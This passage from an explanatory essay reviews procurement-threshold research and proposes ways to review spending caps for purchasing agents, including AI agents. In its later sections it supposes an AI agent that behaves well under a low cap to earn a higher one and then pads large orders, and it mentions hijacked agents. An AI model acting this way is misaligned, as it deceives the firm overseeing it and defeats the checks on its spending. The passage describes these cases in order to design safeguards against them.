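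A spike in purchases just below the threshold shows that officials dislike what happens above it, and the size of the spike indicates how much they will give up to stay below. Finding out whether they are avoiding useless paperwork or useful scrutiny also requires data on how the purchases turned out.

### Comparing outcomes around a threshold

The simplest comparison is between purchases just below the threshold and those just above it. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) makes this comparison for public works in Italy, where buyers below a threshold could more easily choose which firms to invite. When buyers had this freedom, the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly, but the results were no worse and may have been better.

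This comparison assumes that purchases on either side of the line are similar. It fails if, for example, corrupt officials are more likely than honest ones to adjust a purchase to stay below the line. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found such sorting in the Czech Republic after a reform let officials preselect bidders for contracts below new thresholds. Contracts bunched below the thresholds, especially in construction and services. Among the manipulated contracts, the chance that the winner was a firm that could hide its owners tripled.

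A Hungarian reform shows how much sorting can distort the comparison. From 2011, officials could choose which bidders to invite to compete for contracts worth up to 25 million forints, then about $90,000. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, found that winning firms just below the threshold were about 32% less productive than those just above it. After he used pre-reform data to correct for sorting, the estimated productivity loss from the officials' freedom was 12%. The correction lowered the estimated price increase from 9% to 8%.

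A change in the threshold allows a better test, because the same size of contract is under strict rules in one period and light ones in the next. In the US, contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 moved to the simpler procedures in 2011. Relative to smaller contracts, whose rules had not changed, Carril found that:

- cost overruns fell by $2,800 per contract, or 32%
- delays fell by 5.7 days, or 7%
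- the number of later modifications fell by 7.5%
- the share of contracts signed in the last week of the financial year, when offices rush to spend, fell by 10%.

The change brought in some contracts that the stricter rules had deterred, so the contracts in this range were not exactly the same as before. Carril argues that if the stricter rules screened effectively, these added contracts should have been worse than average, so the true improvement was probably larger than measured. But none of the measures shows whether the government overpaid, and an official who agrees to a generous price at the start may well have fewer overruns later.

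Italy moved its thresholds in 2006, which gave public bodies less freedom. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues (2022) found in *Procurement with Manipulation* that this reduced manipulation of project values but worsened results. Before the change, bodies run by appointed officials, such as ministries, had set the value of many projects just below the thresholds. These projects finished sooner, had smaller overruns, and went to firms at less risk of financial failure. Bodies run by elected officials, such as town councils, did not manipulate values, perhaps because they feared a scandal.

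The Czech Republic later lowered its construction threshold from 20 million to 10 million crowns in 2012, then raised it to 50 million in 2016 (Celis, Titl and Schotanus, *Discretion and Political Favoritism*, early presentation, 2024). In the published paper, *Discretion and political favoritism*, Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) found that the tighter limit lowered final prices, except on contracts that went to politically connected firms, while the looser limit left prices unchanged. The two reforms affected different ranges of contracts, so a firm cannot assume that reversing a change will reverse its effect.

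### Estimating the best level

Data from before and after a threshold change cover only the range in which the threshold moved. To estimate the best threshold, a researcher needs a model of what officials want and what the rules cost.

In Carril's model, some officials share the government's aims, while others overpay because they are corrupt or lazy. Strict rules prevent the overpayment but add a cost to every contract they cover, which Carril estimates at $12,800 on average. This cost is fixed, while the possible waste grows with the contract, so the rules are worth applying only above a certain contract size. Carril also estimates that officials who share the government's aims handle 82% of contracts. On these estimates, the best threshold is $295,000, or about $345,000 in 2019 dollars. For a contract of that size, the rules recover their cost if they save about 4.3% of the price.

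The estimate is well outside the range of the data, which ran from $50,000 to $200,000. It would also be lower if corruption reduced public trust as well as wasting money, or if a higher threshold attracted dishonest officials. Policy has moved towards the estimate. Congress approved a threshold of $250,000, and an inflation adjustment raised it to $350,000 in October 2025. Carril's figure is roughly $435,000 in 2025 prices, so by his estimate the threshold was still too low. The October adjustment also raised the limit for "micro-purchases", which need no competing quotations, to $15,000.

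Szucs reached the opposite conclusion for Hungary, where his simulations put the best threshold at about 6 million forints ($21,000), far below the actual 25 million. He also found that a low threshold could do better than no threshold. Officials who wanted to favour a firm shrank their contracts to qualify for the easier procedure, so the least productive firms received a smaller share of total spending. Above about 15 million forints, the harm from the extra freedom outweighed this benefit.

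Molander (2014), in *Public Procurement in the European Union*, compared the average gain from following procurement rules in Sweden with their average administrative cost, and put the best threshold at only €5,000 to €6,000. These figures don't apply directly to other organisations, because the cost of the rules, the honesty of officials and the outcomes the researchers measured all differ.

### Why more freedom helped in some places and not in others

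One possible explanation, based on the theory of delegation, is that officials in the US and Italy may have been less biased than those in Hungary and the Czech Republic. Szucs has direct evidence of bias. Officials chose the freer procedure more often when a firm connected to the governing party was bidding, and were willing to give up more of the contract's value to use it. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2024), confirms that connected firms benefited.

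The American evidence on bias is weaker. Carril inferred the 82% largely from the better performance of contracts below the threshold, without observing officials' motives, so the figure can't independently explain that performance. Some legal experts had already argued that both accountability and performance declined after reforms in 1994 and 1995 gave US officials more freedom, according to an article on VoxEU.

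The studies also measured different things.

| Country | Price when officials had more freedom | Winning firms | Performance after the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (Carril) | Not measured against value | Not measured | Fewer delays and overruns |
| Italy (Coviello and colleagues) | Mixed | Less risky, more often the same firm | Fewer delays and overruns |
| Hungary (Szucs) | Higher | Less productive, more often connected | Not measured |
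| Czech Republic (Palguta and Pertold) | Higher | More often anonymously owned | Not measured |

Giving officials more freedom looks beneficial in the studies that measured delays and overruns, but harmful in those that measured mainly prices and who won the contracts. The results might disagree less if every study measured all of these outcomes. For example, a Hungarian official who paid 8% more may sometimes have received better work.

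The bias of the people who monitor officials matters too. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) reports a field experiment that tested this in Punjab, Pakistan, with 600 officers who bought ordinary supplies for public offices. Officers normally needed a government auditor's approval before they could pay a supplier. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group cash to spend without this approval and limited the documents that the auditor could demand from them.

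The prices these officers paid fell by 9% on average, with no loss of quality. The effect was stronger where the auditor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses for good purchasing had little effect overall and worked only where the auditor did not cause delays.

Because the researchers assigned the freedom at random, sorting cannot explain these results. Studying officials alone can mislead because lowering a threshold moves decisions to a reviewer, which helps only if the reviewer does better. In Punjab, some reviewers were a bigger problem than the officers they supervised. Bias on both sides probably explains much of the difference between countries, but only the Pakistani study tested this with an experiment.

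### Letting an agent earn more authority

Besides moving a limit because it has learned something about the agent, a principal can use future limits as a reward. *Power Dynamics in Organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017) studies a principal that cannot pay an agent but can promise it more freedom later. The agent gains authority when it chooses the project the principal prefers over its own favourite, and loses authority if it keeps choosing its favourite. The principal eventually has to keep its promises, so the agent's authority can become permanent and no longer fit current needs.

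Lipnowski and Ramos (2020), in *Repeated Delegation*, study an agent that wants every project approved and a principal that wants only the good ones. The best arrangement works like an account that grows while the agent holds back, and the agent can later spend the balance even on bad projects. But more experience does not always lead to more freedom, because in the long run the relationship moves to a stricter regime in which the principal accepts no bad projects and turns down some good ones.

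In both models the principal knows the agent's bias from the start, so a good record shows that the agent responded to the promise of more freedom, not that it is a better agent than the principal thought. The promise works only if the agent cares about its future authority. An AI agent that starts each task with no memory of the last may not respond to it, and its record is then useful only as evidence of how it tends to behave.

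Users give AI agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that they had switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong.

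The figures do not show that the extra freedom was justified. People who had bad experiences may have stopped using the product, leaving more trusting users in the experienced group. Approval fatigue would also lead people to switch off the prompts. To find out whether the looser limits were right, a researcher would need to compare how much damage agents did in sessions with and without approval on similar tasks.

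### How little a clean record under a cap can prove

Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its new agent is badly biased. The agent then places 100 small orders under a $1,000 cap, and audits find nothing wrong. The right conclusion depends on how a badly biased agent would have behaved under that cap.

If a bad agent would misbehave on 2% of small orders, it would have only a 13% chance of completing 100 of them without a fault. A clean record over 100 small orders therefore lowers the probability that this agent is bad from 10% to about 1.5%. But if a bad agent would misbehave only on large orders, good and bad agents would both have clean records on small ones, and the probability would stay at 10% however many small orders this agent completed.

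An agent that cares about its future authority may also behave well in order to get its cap raised. Suppose it could pad small orders by $200 each, and the larger orders allowed under a higher cap by $2,000 each. If it leaves 50 small orders unpadded, it gives up $10,000, which it recovers by padding five large orders once the firm raises the cap. The more a firm relies on good behaviour to decide when to raise a cap, the more reason such an agent has to behave well until then.

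An agent's record can mislead even if the agent isn't acting strategically. A purchasing system may handle small repeat orders perfectly but fail at tenders, which it has never had to run. A new version of an AI model may also behave differently from the one that produced the record, so the firm should treat the old record as weak evidence about the new version.

To learn what an agent does above the cap, the firm has to let it exceed the cap sometimes. It could ask the agent to state the amount it wants, approve one in ten of the requests above the cap in full, and reduce the rest to the cap. Because any request might be approved, an agent that cares only about the current order does best to answer truthfully. The firm can then compare the amount requested with the amount it turned out to need.

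For the agent that overspends by $2,000 under an $8,000 cap, this trial would raise the average loss by less than 4%. With 250 orders a year, about 100 would reach the cap, and ten of those would go through in full. The firm should choose the ten at random, since a manager would probably pick the most convincing requests. It also needs a higher, fixed limit on the trial orders, so that one bad request cannot do serious damage. An agent that hopes to earn a higher cap may still understate what it wants, which is a reason to continue the trial after raising the cap.

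### A procedure for reviewing a limit

A firm can put these checks together in a review every three or six months:

1. **Log every request, including refused ones.** Record the amount requested, the amount allowed, the supplier, the version of the agent, any review and its result. Once the goods are used, add the amount that the firm actually needed.
2. **Sample the orders at the cap.** Work out the right size of about 50 of them and take the average. With a $7,000 cap and the $2,000 bias, a sample of 50 gives the average to within about $400 either way.
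3. **Look for changes in behaviour around the limit.** Count orders just below it, repeated small orders from one supplier, and needs that nobody ordered for.
4. **Move the cap to the average need in the sample.** Leave it alone if the two are within the sampling error, because a cap that is $400 out costs very little.
5. **Test an increase on part of the work first.** Raise the cap for some randomly chosen branches or types of order, and compare them with the rest before extending the change.

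Several signs help to confirm the direction:

| What the firm finds | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Capped orders should have been larger, on average, than the cap | Too tight |
| Staff give up or delay purchases that the firm needs | Too tight |
| Careful reviewers approve nearly every request above the limit and still catch planted bad ones | Too tight |
| Capped orders should have been smaller, on average, than the cap | Too loose |
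| Audits find heavy padding, but few orders reach the cap | Too loose |
| Many orders sit just below the limit | Unclear until the firm checks what it needed |
| Agents split large orders into small ones | The firm needs a limit on the total, whatever the level of the cap |

The fourth step moves the cap only part of the way to its best level, as in the repeated averaging that led from $7,000 towards $8,000. Partial moves suit a firm with small samples, because a sampling error in one review does limited harm before the next review corrects it.

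If the limit also protects against fraud or malfunction, the firm should confirm before each increase that it could afford to lose the most a hijacked agent could spend under the new limit. A year without fraud does not justify skipping this check, because the losses the limit guards against may happen less than once a year.
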